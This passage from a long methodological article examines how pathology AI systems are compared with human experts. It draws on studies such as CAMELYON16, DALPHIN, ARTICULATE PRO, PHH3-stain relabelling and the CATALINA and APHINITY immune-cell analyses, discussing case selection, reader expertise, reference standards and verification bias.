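Researchers have a reasonable argument for dropping disputed cases. If two experts score a tumour 0, two score it 1+ and one scores it 2+, any single reference score is close to arbitrary. Marking an AI right or wrong against that score adds noise, which tends to make good and bad systems look more alike. On slides where a clear majority of experts agree, a mismatch with the reference is more likely to be a real error by the AI. If the AI does well on these slides, researchers can say with some confidence that it handles the cases everyone should get right, and a system that fails them is not worth testing further.

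Disputed cases may also be handled differently in practice. Laboratories order a gene test for tumours that score 2+, and pathologists ask colleagues about slides they are unsure of. Dropping a few cases may make little difference. When Elmore and colleagues left out 17 of their 240 breast biopsies because the panel's answer was open to doubt, the results hardly changed.

But 28 of 120 slides is nearly a quarter, and those patients still need a score. For HER2-low tumours in particular, pathologists would most like help with the disputed slides. A developer can fairly claim that an AI matches pathologists on tumours with a clear score, but the claim becomes misleading when the summary omits the word "clear" and the AI is sold for every slide.

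### What a fair report would show

A fair report would state how the researchers chose the cases, how many they excluded and why. It would give the results for the AI and the pathologists at each level of difficulty, with the number of cases, so that readers can calculate the average for their own hospital's mix of cases. The levels should be set before the test, by a rule or by people other than the pathologists being tested, and the report should say who set them.

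Adding hard cases to a test set gives a much more precise measure of how well a reader does on them. A set of 1,000 consecutive breast biopsies would contain 40 to 100 cases of atypia. If an AI were right on 60% of 60 such cases, the uncertainty would be about 12 percentage points in either direction. With 300 cases, it would be between 5 and 6 points. Researchers who add hard cases then need to reweight the results to a realistic mix before they report an overall figure.

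Reweighting adds uncertainty because the shares of easy and hard cases vary between hospitals and over time. Atypia alone ranges from 4% to 10% of breast biopsies. *Pathologic findings from the breast cancer surveillance consortium* (Weaver, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2006), one source of such figures, used records from 1996 to 2001, and screening has changed since then. It is therefore more useful to report the overall result for several plausible mixtures, along with the share of hard cases at which the AI and the pathologists perform equally well. For the AI in the earlier example, that share is one sixth, and a hospital that knows its own cases can tell whether its share is above or below that.

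For disputed cases, the report can compare how answers are distributed without naming a correct one. If five experts split three to two between scores of 0 and 1+ on many slides, an AI that splits its answers between the same two scores is behaving like an expert, while one that gives 3+ is not. The report could also show whether the AI was less confident on those slides, because users need to know when specialists disagree about a tumour, and a firm score doesn't show them that.

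## Which pathologists, under which conditions, make a fair comparison?

Even on a fixed set of slides, the human baseline depends on who reads them, how long they have and what else they can consult. CAMELYON16, a contest for AI systems that look for breast cancer in lymph nodes, had two human baselines for the same 129 slides. The best AI was far ahead of one and roughly level with the other.

### Two hours or thirty

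When surgeons remove a breast cancer, they often also take out the sentinel lymph nodes, which the cancer would reach first if it spread. A pathologist then searches the nodes for deposits of cancer, called metastases. *Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for detection of lymph node metastases* (Ehteshami Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition to develop algorithms for this task. The organisers collected one slide from each of 399 patients at two Dutch hospitals, released 270 for training and kept 129 for the test, 49 of which contained metastases. Teams from around the world submitted 32 algorithms.

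Two students outlined the metastases, and a pathologist checked every slide. The researchers added an antibody stain to the difficult slides and to every slide that looked free of cancer. The stain marks cytokeratin, a protein found in breast cancer cells but usually not in lymph node cells. It showed small deposits that are easy to miss on the routine slide, so the reference could reveal mistakes that most pathologists would make.

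For the first baseline, 11 pathologists read the routinely stained glass slides through a microscope. One was in training, and three had a special interest in breast disease. The organisers gave them two hours, just under a minute per slide, because four other pathologists had found this pace realistic in a trial. The 11 readers were allowed to run over, and took between 72 and 180 minutes. For the second baseline, one experienced pathologist examined scans of the same slides with no time limit and took about 30 hours, or 14 minutes per slide.

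| | 11 pathologists (average) | One pathologist | Best AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 129 slides | About 2 hours | About 30 hours | Not compared |
| Sensitivity | 62.8% | 93.8% | Depends on the threshold |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.7% | Depends on the threshold |
| AUC | 0.810 | 0.966 | 0.994 |

Seven of the 32 algorithms had a significantly higher AUC than the group of 11 pathologists. The best algorithm also had a higher AUC than the pathologist who worked without a time limit, but the difference could have been due to chance. The five best algorithms had a mean AUC of 0.960, slightly below that pathologist's.

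The AUC is a little unfair to people. The pathologists rated each slide on five levels, from "definitely normal" to "definitely tumor", so that the researchers could draw a curve for them. But someone who answered only yes or no, with the group's average sensitivity and specificity, would have an AUC of (0.628 + 0.985) / 2, or 0.81. The confidence ratings therefore added almost nothing to the pathologists' AUC, perhaps because a pathologist who overlooks a deposit has no reason to doubt that the slide is normal. The AI's finer scores let it benefit more from this measure, but they don't explain its whole lead, because all 11 pathologists' sensitivity and specificity fell below the best algorithm's curve.

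Almost all of the metastases the group missed were small. On slides with macrometastases, which are more than 2 millimetres across, the 11 pathologists had an average sensitivity of 92.9%. On slides with only micrometastases, between 0.2 and 2 millimetres, it was 38.3%, and even the best pathologist missed 37.1% of these slides. The top algorithms did about as well as the best pathologists on macrometastases, and ten algorithms had a higher AUC than the best pathologist on micrometastases.

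The organisers had deliberately included many small deposits. Judging from the group's overall sensitivity, about 55% of the positive slides contained only micrometastases. If that share had been 20%, the same pathologists would have found 82% of the positive slides instead of 63%.

Neither baseline quite matches hospital practice. No laboratory could spend 14 minutes on every slide, and the two-hour exercise measured only the first step of the usual process. Dutch laboratories must use the more sensitive antibody stain on any sentinel node that looks clear on the routine slide, so a quick first look does less harm. Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists may rely on this second check, and the 11 may have done so out of habit during the exercise. An AI has little room to find more cancers than the whole process does, though it might save stains or time.

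Even the unhurried pathologist missed 27.6% of the deposits when she marked each one separately, though she raised no false alarms. The best algorithm found as many as she did while raising 1.25 false alarms per 100 normal slides, and it found more when the researchers allowed it more false alarms. This is good evidence that an AI can search a slide more thoroughly than a careful specialist, but the comparison included only one specialist, and another might have done better or worse.

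### Experts, semi-experts and trainees

Later researchers have tested much broader skills than finding cancer in a lymph node. DALPHIN, which Lems and colleagues published in May 2026, covers 14 subspecialties of pathology with 1,236 images from 300 cases. For each question, the pathologist who contributed the case picked up to four close-up regions, and the researchers added a low-resolution overview of the slide. Readers therefore only had to recognise the lesion, whereas the main difficulty in CAMELYON16 was finding it.

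The benchmark has six tasks. A reader names the organ, says whether the image shows a tumour, and classifies any tumour as benign, in situ, malignant or of uncertain behaviour. The reader also gives a diagnosis, then answers a multiple-choice question and an open question that the contributor wrote for that case.

Lems and colleagues divided their 31 pathologists into three levels for each subspecialty. Experts had more than ten years' experience in it and peer recognition, for example as a source of second opinions. Semi-experts worked in it routinely but lacked the experience or the recognition. Non-experts were residents (trainees), or recently qualified pathologists who did not routinely work in the subspecialty, although the paper's results describe this group only as residents.

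The pathologists read only 115 of the 300 cases because reading all of them would have taken too long. One expert and three non-experts read each of the 115, and two semi-experts also read 60 of them. The three AI models answered the questions for all 300 cases: PathChat+, which was built for pathology and run by its own developers, and two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

The table gives scores for the cases that people also read. Bold marks tasks where the researchers found no statistically significant difference between a model and the experts on any of their measures.

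| Task and measure | Experts | Non-experts | PathChat+ | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ (score with partial credit) | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Tumour or not (F1) | 0.97 | 0.93 | **0.95** | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Tumour behaviour (kappa) | 0.78 | 0.65 | **0.71** | **0.62** | 0.38 |
| Diagnosis (similarity of meaning) | 0.88 | 0.79 | **0.86** | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Multiple choice (accuracy) | 84% | 76% | **77%** | 70% | **78%** |
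| Open question (similarity of meaning) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | **0.63** | 0.61 |

PathChat+ was statistically indistinguishable from the experts on four tasks, Gemini on two and GPT-5 on one. A small test can miss a real difference, so these results don't show that the models were as good as the experts. Gemini's kappa on tumour behaviour was below that of the non-experts, yet it counts as a match with the experts because there were only 78 cases. Similarly, PathChat+ scored 77% on the multiple-choice questions, much closer to the non-experts' 76% than to the experts' 84%.

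The open questions are also weak evidence. Experts, non-experts and all three models scored between 0.61 and 0.64 on the measure in the table, which uses a language model to compare an answer's meaning with the reference. A measure that barely separates specialists from trainees can't show that an AI has reached a specialist's level. PathChat+ gave longer explanations than the others, which lowered its score on another text measure.

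PathChat+'s score may also understate its ability to identify organs. Across all 300 cases, its answer to 36 of the organ questions was that the image contained no normal tissue to identify, and these answers received no credit. Nearly half of them were for soft tissue tumours, which grow in tissue such as fat and muscle.

### What DALPHIN leaves out

DALPHIN uses one expert per case, so it can't measure how often two experts would agree. Any personal habits of that expert become part of the "expert level" for the case. Two semi-experts read each of 60 cases, which provides a partial check, but those cases cover only half of the subspecialties.

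The contributing pathologist, who supplied the reference answers, had seen the whole slide, the patient's clinical details and the results of other tests. The reference is therefore better than another opinion based only on the image. But the experts sometimes had too little information to reach the same answer, so their score understates how well they do at work. Although the models were given the same images, the missing information is a greater handicap for an expert who normally uses history and extra stains than for a model that never had them.

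At least seven of the readers had also helped to collect the cases, and anyone who recognised a case would have had an advantage. The models had help from their instructions, which said that the lesion might not be a tumour. This reminder was added because the models had mostly considered tumours without it in a pilot study. Readers could consult textbooks and journal articles but not AI, and they had no time limit.

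The choice of cases probably matters most. Contributors included a case only if the routine stain, or a similar one, was enough to establish the diagnosis, and they picked cases with a characteristic appearance. Of the 224 tumours in the behaviour task, seven were of uncertain behaviour and three were in situ. PathChat+ never chose either category, so it got all ten wrong, but this barely affected its score. Pathologists in the breast and melanoma studies disagreed most on these intermediate categories.

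When experts and non-experts misjudged a benign or malignant tumour on this task, they tended to call it in situ or uncertain, while the models more often confused benign with malignant. Across all 224 tumours, GPT-5 called 33.5% of the malignant ones benign, compared with 10.8% for PathChat+ and 8.9% for Gemini. An uncertain diagnosis usually prompts more tests, but a confident benign diagnosis may end the investigation.

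In the main test, both people and models answered the questions about a case in sequence and could not go back. When the researchers gave the models each question separately, Gemini and GPT-5 did significantly better on multiple choice, because a wrong diagnosis no longer carried over to later questions. In one case in the main test, both misdiagnosed actinic keratosis, a sun-damaged patch of skin, and then refused to answer the question about it, saying it didn't apply.

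### Harder and rarer diagnoses

Lems and colleagues sorted the diagnoses by whether the Dutch training curriculum requires basic, broad or in-depth knowledge of them. They also separated common cancers from rare ones, which affect fewer than 6 people in 100,000 a year. The table gives the similarity scores for the diagnosis task.

| Cases | Number | Experts | Non-experts | PathChat+ | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
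|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Broad | 23 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| In-depth | 20 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Common cancers | 19 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Rare cancers | 33 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

PathChat+ scored higher than the experts on basic diagnoses and common cancers, and lower on harder diagnoses and rarer cancers. At these scores, PathChat+ and the experts would tie overall if a little over a quarter of the cases were harder than basic. In the test, 37% were. The groups are too small to draw firm conclusions from any single gap, and the researchers did no significance tests on them, but the direction is plausible because knowledge of unusual diseases distinguishes experts from other pathologists.

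Oddly, experts did worse on basic cases than on harder ones. They scored 0.93 on tumours and 0.76 on other conditions, perhaps because non-tumour diagnoses depend more on clinical information the readers lacked, or have more possible names. If the basic group contained more non-tumour cases, that would explain the result.

The scores also understate the gap between the experts and the weaker readers, because a wrong answer can score well above 0 if its meaning resembles that of the right one. On in-depth cases, the experts scored 0.80 on a stricter measure that counts shared words, compared with 0.62 for PathChat+, 0.32 for the non-experts, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.23 for GPT-5.

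PathChat+ did better on average than a pathologist without expertise in the relevant subspecialty, and worse than one with it. When a patient has a rare cancer, a small hospital without such an expert might benefit from the AI, but it might benefit more from sending the slides to an expert elsewhere.

These results are for the September 2025 versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both companies have since released newer models. Developers can submit a new model's answers through the benchmark's website, Grand Challenge's *Digital Pathology AI Copilot Benchmark (DALPHIN)*, which publishes the scores but withholds the reference answers so that nobody can train a model on them. There is still no human score to compare with a new model's score on all 300 cases, because the pathologists read only 115 of them.

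### How the mix of readers changes the baseline

A group of readers has a mix of experience, just as a test set has a mix of easy and hard cases. A study of skin lesions measured the effect of this mix of experience with far more readers than any of the pathology studies here. As LaGrego reports in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Julien Anriot and colleagues tested 652 physicians on 1,117 cases from an online platform. The cases included uncommon and difficult lesions, and the photographs varied in quality. Readers chose among nine diagnostic categories.

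| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| An older type of neural network | 56.7% |
| Physicians with less than a year's experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying device) | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm, a newer AI model, with the magnified image only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with more than ten years' experience | 74.2% |

PanDerm outperformed physicians with less than three years' experience, matched those with three to ten years and did worse than those with more than ten. Any of these results could be reported as the main finding. A group split evenly between the least and most experienced physicians would average 66.7%, and PanDerm would clearly outperform it. Such a mixed group would outperform PanDerm only if more than about 87% of its members were from the most experienced category. Researchers who recruit whichever physicians are available may therefore determine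 the result by accident.

The results also depended on the task. When the only question was whether a lesion was benign or malignant, PanDerm had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the physicians' combined opinion. PanDerm's specificity was 94% and its balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82. If both figures come from the same threshold, its sensitivity was about 70%, so it missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions. The most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity.

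Pathologists' expertise has a similar but smaller effect. In the American breast biopsy study, those who read the most breast cases outscored those who read the fewest by 8 points, slightly more than the AI's 7-point lead over four pathologists in the HER2 study. A developer could create or erase a lead of this size by recruiting different pathologists.

The most useful comparison is usually with whoever would read the slide if the hospital didn't have the AI. For prostate biopsies, that is a specialist at a specialist centre, while at a small hospital it may be a generalist who sees a few such biopsies a week. Researchers who claim that an AI matches pathologists therefore need to specify which pathologists they mean.

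### What pathologists can use at work

Most tests also take away information that pathologists normally have. One remedy is to give both sides the same information, as Anriot and colleagues did with one version of PanDerm. When it received clinical photographs and patient details as well as the magnified image, its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 66.3%. The extra information evidently didn't help this model, so a test that supplies only the image suits the AI better.

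The ARTICULATE PRO study gives some idea of how much a test on a single image leaves out. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes the study, which followed pathologists at three specialist centres in England's National Health Service for about two years from June 2022. They used Paige Prostate, a commercial AI that highlights suspicious areas on prostate biopsies and suggests a grade. Pathologists had the AI's help with 1,049 of the study's 1,613 cases.

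Before the three hospitals introduced the AI, their pathologists ordered immunohistochemistry for 39%, 26% and 40% of cases. At the first hospital, at least one colleague gave a further opinion on 8% of cases, and at the second, a colleague routinely reviewed every case. A baseline of one pathologist using one routine stain would therefore misrepresent how pathologists diagnosed about two-fifths of cases at the first and third hospitals and every case at the second.

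Pathologists diagnose patients, but many AI tests score slides or small samples. *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* reports that a commercial AI had a specificity of 93% on 600 biopsy regions but only 78% on the 100 patients they came from, because a false alarm in any one region makes the patient's whole biopsy suspicious. A hospital that replaced its pathologists' first reading with the AI would see the patient-level specificity.

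### How pathologists behave in a test

Pathologists may be less careful in an exercise than at work, because no patient depends on the answer, or more careful, because somebody will mark it. CAMELYON16 and DALPHIN can't separate these effects from skill. ARTICULATE PRO comes closer, because its pathologists were diagnosing real patients, though they knew they were in a study.

In the study's third phase, pathologists at two of the hospitals completed each case as usual, including any extra stains and second opinions, and locked in their report before seeing the AI's output. Another pathologist helped settle significant discrepancies before the report became final. Of 386 reports, 21 (5.4%) changed. Nineteen of these changes were to the grade, and one patient's diagnosis changed from benign to low-grade cancer. Local boards judged that five of the 21 changes could have affected the patient's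 care.

Reader tests had suggested a much bigger effect. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, a review of commercial systems, describes a study in which an earlier version of the same AI raised pathologists' sensitivity from 74% to 90% on 232 slides. In the hospitals, seeing the AI's output led pathologists to move only two of the 386 patients out of the benign category. The results aren't directly comparable, because one counts slides and the other patients, and the hospital pathologists were specialists with their usual stains and colleagues. But reader tests differ from practice in these same ways, which may make pathologists look much worse in the test than they are at work.

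Even in the hospitals, knowing that the AI would check the slide next influenced at least one unaided reading. In the case that changed from benign to low-grade cancer, the pathologist had already noticed the tiny suspicious area and considered ordering a stain. Instead, the pathologist left the area as probably benign and expected the AI to flag it, which it did. Without the AI, the pathologist would probably have ordered the stain and found the cancer anyway. So one of the two diagnoses that the AI appeared to correct was partly a result of the study's design.

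The researchers also suspect that some pathologists became too cautious, overthinking cases so that the AI wouldn't find something they had missed. At one hospital, pathologists diagnosed 9.2% of patients with atypical small acinar proliferation, a label for a few suspicious glands that fall short of a cancer diagnosis. The rate had been 5.9% before the hospital introduced the AI, and it was 3.9% in the final phase, when pathologists could see the AI's output from the start. These differences may be due to chance.

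The AI's measured accuracy also changed between phases, although the product was the same. At that hospital, its specificity was 59% when pathologists committed to a diagnosis before seeing its output and 90% when they saw the output from the start. The third phase included only 39 benign cases there, which may explain much of the difference. The reference standard may also have contributed, because it was the final report, which a pathologist wrote after seeing the AI's output. If pathologists who see the output early tend to accept it on doubtful cases, the AI's measured specificity rises without any improvement in the AI.

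The AI's grades can look good or poor depending on which pathologists they are compared with. Its agreement with the unaided pathologists on grade groups, measured by kappa, was 0.51 at one hospital and 0.38 at the other. The researchers call this similar to what might be expected between pathologists, and it roughly fits the usual range for generalists. But these pathologists were specialists, who tend to agree better, and they had reached a kappa of 0.63 with one another in an exercise before the study. That exercise used different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the AI agreed with these specialists less well than they agreed with one another.

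The researchers had planned the same locked-in readings at the third hospital. They stopped after 11 cases because the extra data entry and compulsory review of discrepancies took too much of the pathologists' time.

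## Can laboratory tests or patient outcomes replace expert opinion?

In CAMELYON16, an antibody stain revealed cancer deposits that most pathologists would have overlooked and that no panel could have found from the routine slides alone. Researchers can get this kind of evidence from another stain, a molecular test, more of the patient's tissue, or what later happened to the patient. Each source can settle questions that experts reading a slide cannot, but someone still has to interpret the result, and doctors usually collect it for only some patients.

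### A stain for dividing cells

Pathologists count dividing cells, called mitotic figures, but on a routine slide a dying cell or an unusually dark nucleus can look like one. An antibody against phosphohistone H3 (PHH3), a protein that cells chemically modify when they start to divide, stains most dividing cells brown.

Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues (2023), in *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species*, used the PHH3 stain to recheck the reference labels for a 2022 contest between AI systems that detect mitotic figures. The test set was 100 tumours of ten types from people, dogs and cats. Two experts had judged each candidate cell on the routine slides, and a third had settled their disagreements. After the contest, the researchers washed out the routine stain, applied PHH3 to the same slices and scanned them again. One expert then overlaid the two images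 and relabelled the cells. This worked for 98 of the 100 tumours.

The new labels contained 15% more mitotic figures than the old ones. The table shows how the original readings score against them.

| Reading of the routine slides | Share of marked cells that were mitotic figures | Share of mitotic figures found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 93% | 61% | 0.736 |
| Second expert | 66% | 75% | 0.700 |
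| Majority vote of the three experts | 82% | 71% | 0.761 |

The majority vote, which had been the reference for the contest, scored 0.761. Of the two experts, the first marked few cells and was usually right, while the second found more mitotic figures but raised many more false alarms.

The best AI had an F1 of 0.764 when measured against the experts' vote. Every AI performed substantially worse against the stain-based labels, finding a smaller share of the mitotic figures and scoring a lower F1, but their ranking barely changed.

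Aubreville and colleagues conclude that the AI systems are in the range of human experts. They base this on F1 scores from earlier studies, 0.563 for human breast cancer and 0.79 for a skin tumour in dogs. The experts in those studies read other slides and were scored against other references, and the range is wide enough to include the scores of all nine teams. The two experts' scores in the table are a better baseline, because those experts read the contest's own slides and were scored against a reference that their votes did not decide.

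### When the stain shows what the slide does not

The researchers re-examined the 29% of mitotic figures that the majority vote had missed. Only 1% of these were clear mitotic figures that the experts had overlooked, and about 88% had a borderline appearance. Some of the borderline cells were out of focus, for example, and others were in an early phase of division that resembles cell death. In most cases, the routine image probably didn't contain enough information for anyone to give the right answer.

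Ganz, Marzahl and colleagues (2024), in *Information mismatch in PHH3-assisted mitosis annotation leads to interpretation shifts*, asked 13 pathologists to mark mitotic figures in 20 image regions, first on the routine stain alone and later with the PHH3 stain as well. The researchers compared each pathologist's marks with the cells that at least six of the other 12 had marked. The average F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.74 with the PHH3 stain.

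Agreement on the number of mitotic figures per region rose too, with the intraclass correlation going from 0.90 to 0.99. These figures describe the average of all 13 pathologists' counts, which is much more reliable than one person's. The standard conversion to a single reader is

single-reader reliability = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

where R is the reliability of the average and k the number of readers. It gives about 0.41 for one pathologist with the routine stain and 0.88 with both stains. A paper that quoted only the 0.90 would make the unaided human baseline look far stronger than it is.

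With both stains, at least six pathologists agreed on 308 mitotic figures that had not reached this level of agreement before. Three other pathologists then looked at those cells on the routine image alone, and for 172 of them (56%) at least two of the three judged that nobody could recognise the cell as dividing. The three agreed poorly about which cells these were (Fleiss' kappa 0.20). The added stain therefore made pathologists more consistent about which cells were dividing, but deciding which of those cells could be recognised on the routine image still depended on expert opinion.

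This matters for AI because most detectors receive only the routine stain. Ganz and colleagues trained such detectors on either routine or stain-assisted labels. Both kinds of detector scored worse against the stain-assisted labels, and training on those labels did not help. A detector that received images of both stains benefited from the more consistent labels.

The right reference depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that an AI counts all the dividing cells, both the AI and a pathologist should be marked down for missing those that can't be recognised on the routine stain. If the claim is that it reads routine slides as well as a pathologist, those cells only add noise. Using the higher count could also distort grading, because grading schemes set their cutoffs using counts from routine slides. An AI that learned to count 15% more mitotic figures could put some tumours in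 a higher grade although the tumours themselves were no different.

The stain isn't a perfect marker either. It already colours cells in the earliest phase of division, when they still look ordinary, and it fades in the last phase, when the routine stain shows division clearly. In *Mitosis Detection in the Wild*, Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) therefore had one pathologist sort cells by both stain and shape in the new images for the contest's next round, in 2025. A cell with the marker counted as an imposter if its shape suggested one, and a cell without the marker could count as a mitotic figure if it looked like one. A second pathologist then judged each cell from the routine image alone, and a third broke ties.

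The first two pathologists agreed at a kappa of only 0.48. The best AI reached an F1 of 0.740 against the resulting labels. These labels are a fairer reference for an AI that sees only routine slides, but experts still decide disputed cells by vote, with the stain as one piece of evidence.

### More tissue from the same patient

If a surgeon removes the whole lesion after a needle biopsy, the larger specimen can establish what the patient had. It is much less useful for judging whether someone read the biopsy correctly, because it can reveal disease that the biopsy didn't.

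Suppose 100 women have a biopsy diagnosis of DCIS, and surgery finds invasive cancer in 20 of them. In five of the 20, the biopsy slide contained invasive cells that the pathologist overlooked. In the other 15, the needle missed the invasive part. If researchers use the surgical result as the reference, even a flawless reader of the biopsies would find only five of the 20 invasive cancers, a sensitivity of 25%.

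An AI could conceivably score higher than that if DCIS next to an invasive cancer looks slightly different from other DCIS. This prediction would be useful, but it would be about tissue that isn't on the slide, and the pathologists were asked only what the slide shows. A fair comparison would also ask them to estimate the risk of invasive cancer elsewhere in the breast.

Cutting more slices from the same block doesn't always help, because the structure in question may be gone, as Egevad and colleagues found with some of their prostate cores. Examining more of a tumour can also change the mitotic count. According to Aubreville and colleagues, pathologists often fail to find the region with the most mitotic figures, where they should count under the guidelines. Counting the whole slide could show whether they had chosen the right region, but a person or an AI would still have to do the counting.

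The surgical diagnosis also depends on human judgement, since another pathologist reads the specimen. That pathologist often knows the biopsy diagnosis, in which case the two readings are not independent.

### Only some patients get the extra test

Women whose biopsies look harmless rarely have the surgery that could show the biopsy was wrong. Similarly, laboratories order the HER2 gene test mainly for tumours with an unclear stain. If researchers include only patients who had the surgery or the gene test, each patient's result is reliable, but the overall comparison is distorted because those patients are not representative.

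Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A pathologist with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity calls 180 patients positive, 90 of them correctly. All 180 get a decisive laboratory test. One in ten of the 820 patients the pathologist called negative also gets the test, which adds one patient with the disease and 81 without it. An AI with the same sensitivity and specificity, whose errors are independent of the pathologist's, then reads the slides.

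| | All 1,000 patients | Only the 262 with the laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist's sensitivity | 90% | 99% |
| Pathologist's specificity | 90% | 47% |
| AI's sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| AI's specificity | 90% | 90% |

The pathologist and the AI are equally good, but among the tested patients the pathologist appears to raise false alarms on more than half of the healthy ones. The pathologist's suspicions determined who was tested, so the sample includes nearly all of the pathologist's false alarms but omits most of the correct negatives. The AI's readings played no part in the selection, so its figures are not distorted. If the AI shared some of the pathologist's errors, its figures would shift in the same direction, but by less.

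If the one in ten were chosen at random, counting each of them ten times would restore the pathologist's 90% on both measures. In practice, doctors order extra tests on the negative cases that worry them, so the tested cases don't represent the others and the correction fails. Testing everybody, or a random sample of everybody, avoids the problem but costs more.

### Immune cells and survival

Patient outcomes such as survival seem to offer a benchmark that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a slide. The two breast cancer studies that Xinhua reported in August 2026 used outcomes to compare how well AI and pathologists assess tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes, the immune cells inside a tumour. Patients with more of these cells tend to do better.

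The first study, CATALINA, covered triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the three receptors that most breast cancer drugs target. The researchers ran two existing AI systems on slides from seven randomised trials. According to the ETOP IBCSG Partners Foundation, a research group that contributed to the study, the systems were locked and not retrained. Of 1,759 patients, 1,356 had complete data.

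On a separate set of 220 slides, the AI scores correlated with the pathologists' average score at only 0.38 to 0.47, yet both kinds of score were associated with patient outcomes. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare event rates in patients with higher and lower scores. A ratio of 0.73 means that events occurred at 73% of the rate in the comparison group. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

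| Outcome | Pathologists' score | AI's percentage of lymphocytes |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without invasive cancer | 0.73 (0.66–0.82) | 0.80 (0.73–0.89) |
| Survival without distant spread | 0.70 (0.61–0.79) | 0.77 (0.69–0.86) |
| Overall survival | 0.72 (0.63–0.82) | 0.79 (0.70–0.88) |

The pathologists' hazard ratios are slightly stronger, but the intervals overlap, and a hazard ratio also depends on the size of the score difference it describes.

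Two scores can predict survival equally well and still disagree substantially. If each correlates at 0.65 with the immune response that affects survival, and their errors are independent, they would correlate with each other at only 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42, which is in the middle of the range that CATALINA found. They would often rank the same two patients differently.

If that were the only explanation, though, combining the scores should predict survival better than either alone, because some of the errors would cancel out. CATALINA found no such gain, as the AI's score was no longer significantly associated with survival once the pathologists' score was accounted for. The AI may be measuring a noisier version of what the pathologists already see, or the study may have been too small to detect what the AI adds. Either way, the result supports the researchers' recommendation to use the AI where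 no pathologist is available to score the slides, but gives little reason to add it where one is.

### Similar predictions about different patients

The second study used slips from APHINITY, a trial in which women with early HER2-positive breast cancer received standard treatment plus either pertuzumab, a drug that targets HER2, or a placebo. EMJ's *AI Lymphocyte Scoring Refines Breast Cancer Prognosis* summarises the results for 4,262 tumour images. Pathologists agreed well with one another (intraclass correlation 0.84) but less well with the automated methods. Under every method, more immune cells were associated with better outcomes (hazard ratios 0.41 to 0.93).

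The AI would therefore fail a pairwise test of agreement, yet its scores still carried useful information about patients.

Earlier figures from the trial, which Salgado, Lara Gonzalez and colleagues presented at a conference in December 2025, show what modest agreement means for individual patients. Among 2,573 patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, the pathologists' scores put 562 in the group with many immune cells, and the AI's scores put 625 there. The two groups had 372 patients in common, while 253 were only in the AI's group and 190 were only in the pathologists' group.

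| | AI: many immune cells | AI: few | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists: many immune cells | 372 | 190 | 562 |
| Pathologists: few | 253 | 1,758 | 2,011 |
| Total | 625 | 1,948 | 2,573 |

The pathologists' scores and the AI's put similar numbers of patients in the group with many immune cells, but only 372 patients are in both groups. The two methods agree on 83% of patients, with a kappa of about 0.52. Pertuzumab cut the rate of events by 64% in the pathologists' group and by 54% in the AI's. If doctors used such a score to decide who gets the drug, the decision for 443 women would depend on the method, even though both methods identify a group that benefits.

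Because APHINITY assigned pertuzumab at random, researchers can also use it to test the disagreements directly. The journal article reports such a test for a differently defined group. EMJ reports that the AI moved 120 of 1,035 tumours with lymph node spread from "immune-low" to "immune-high". Five-year outcomes differed more between pertuzumab and placebo in those patients than in patients whom both methods called low, which suggests that the AI was right to move at least some of them. To judge the AI against the pathologists, researchers would also need the same analysis for patients like the 190 in the table whom only the pathologists scored high. If those patients benefit too, each method misses patients whom the other identifies.

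### Two camps of lung pathologists

For lymphocytes, a better patient outcome can at least count in favour of one score, but outcomes may help less when experts disagree about what to call something. *Human and AI Collaboration to Embrace Diagnostic Diversity and Redefine Ground Truth* (2025), a Digital Pathology Association conference abstract, describes 18 lung specialists who independently assessed more than 5,000 cases or images of lung adenocarcinoma, a cancer whose growth patterns pathologists often dispute. A statistical analysis sorted 15 of the specialists into two groups, of ten and five, whose members tended to answer alike, and the researchers excluded the other three.

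The researchers then trained a separate AI on each group's consensus. The two AIs' answers correlated about equally strongly with patients' survival, so survival gave no reason to prefer one group's way of reading the slides. The researchers conclude in the abstract that many cases may have no single correct diagnosis, at least until the biology is understood in more detail.

The evidence for that is weaker than it appears, because the two AIs agreed at a kappa of 0.926, and survival data could hardly separate systems that gave nearly the same answers. Perhaps the two groups differed less than the analysis suggested, or training on a consensus removed most of the difference. A better test would include only the patients whom the two groups diagnosed differently.

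Comparing two good readers by patient outcomes takes many patients, because the readers rarely disagree. If they disagree on 5% of 1,000 patients, and a fifth of those 50 die of the cancer within five years, the comparison rests on about ten deaths. A split of six to four would not show which reader was better.

### What outcomes leave open

Treatment is a bigger obstacle for most diagnoses. Suppose surgeons remove skin lesions from 100 patients because a pathologist has called the lesions melanoma. Seventy are melanomas, and surgery cures 65 of them. The other 30 are harmless moles. Ten years later, 95 of the patients are well, and their health doesn't show which 65 were cured and which 30 never had melanoma. Judged by outcomes, an AI that had called every lesion harmless would appear right about those 95 patients and wrong only about the five whose cancer came back.

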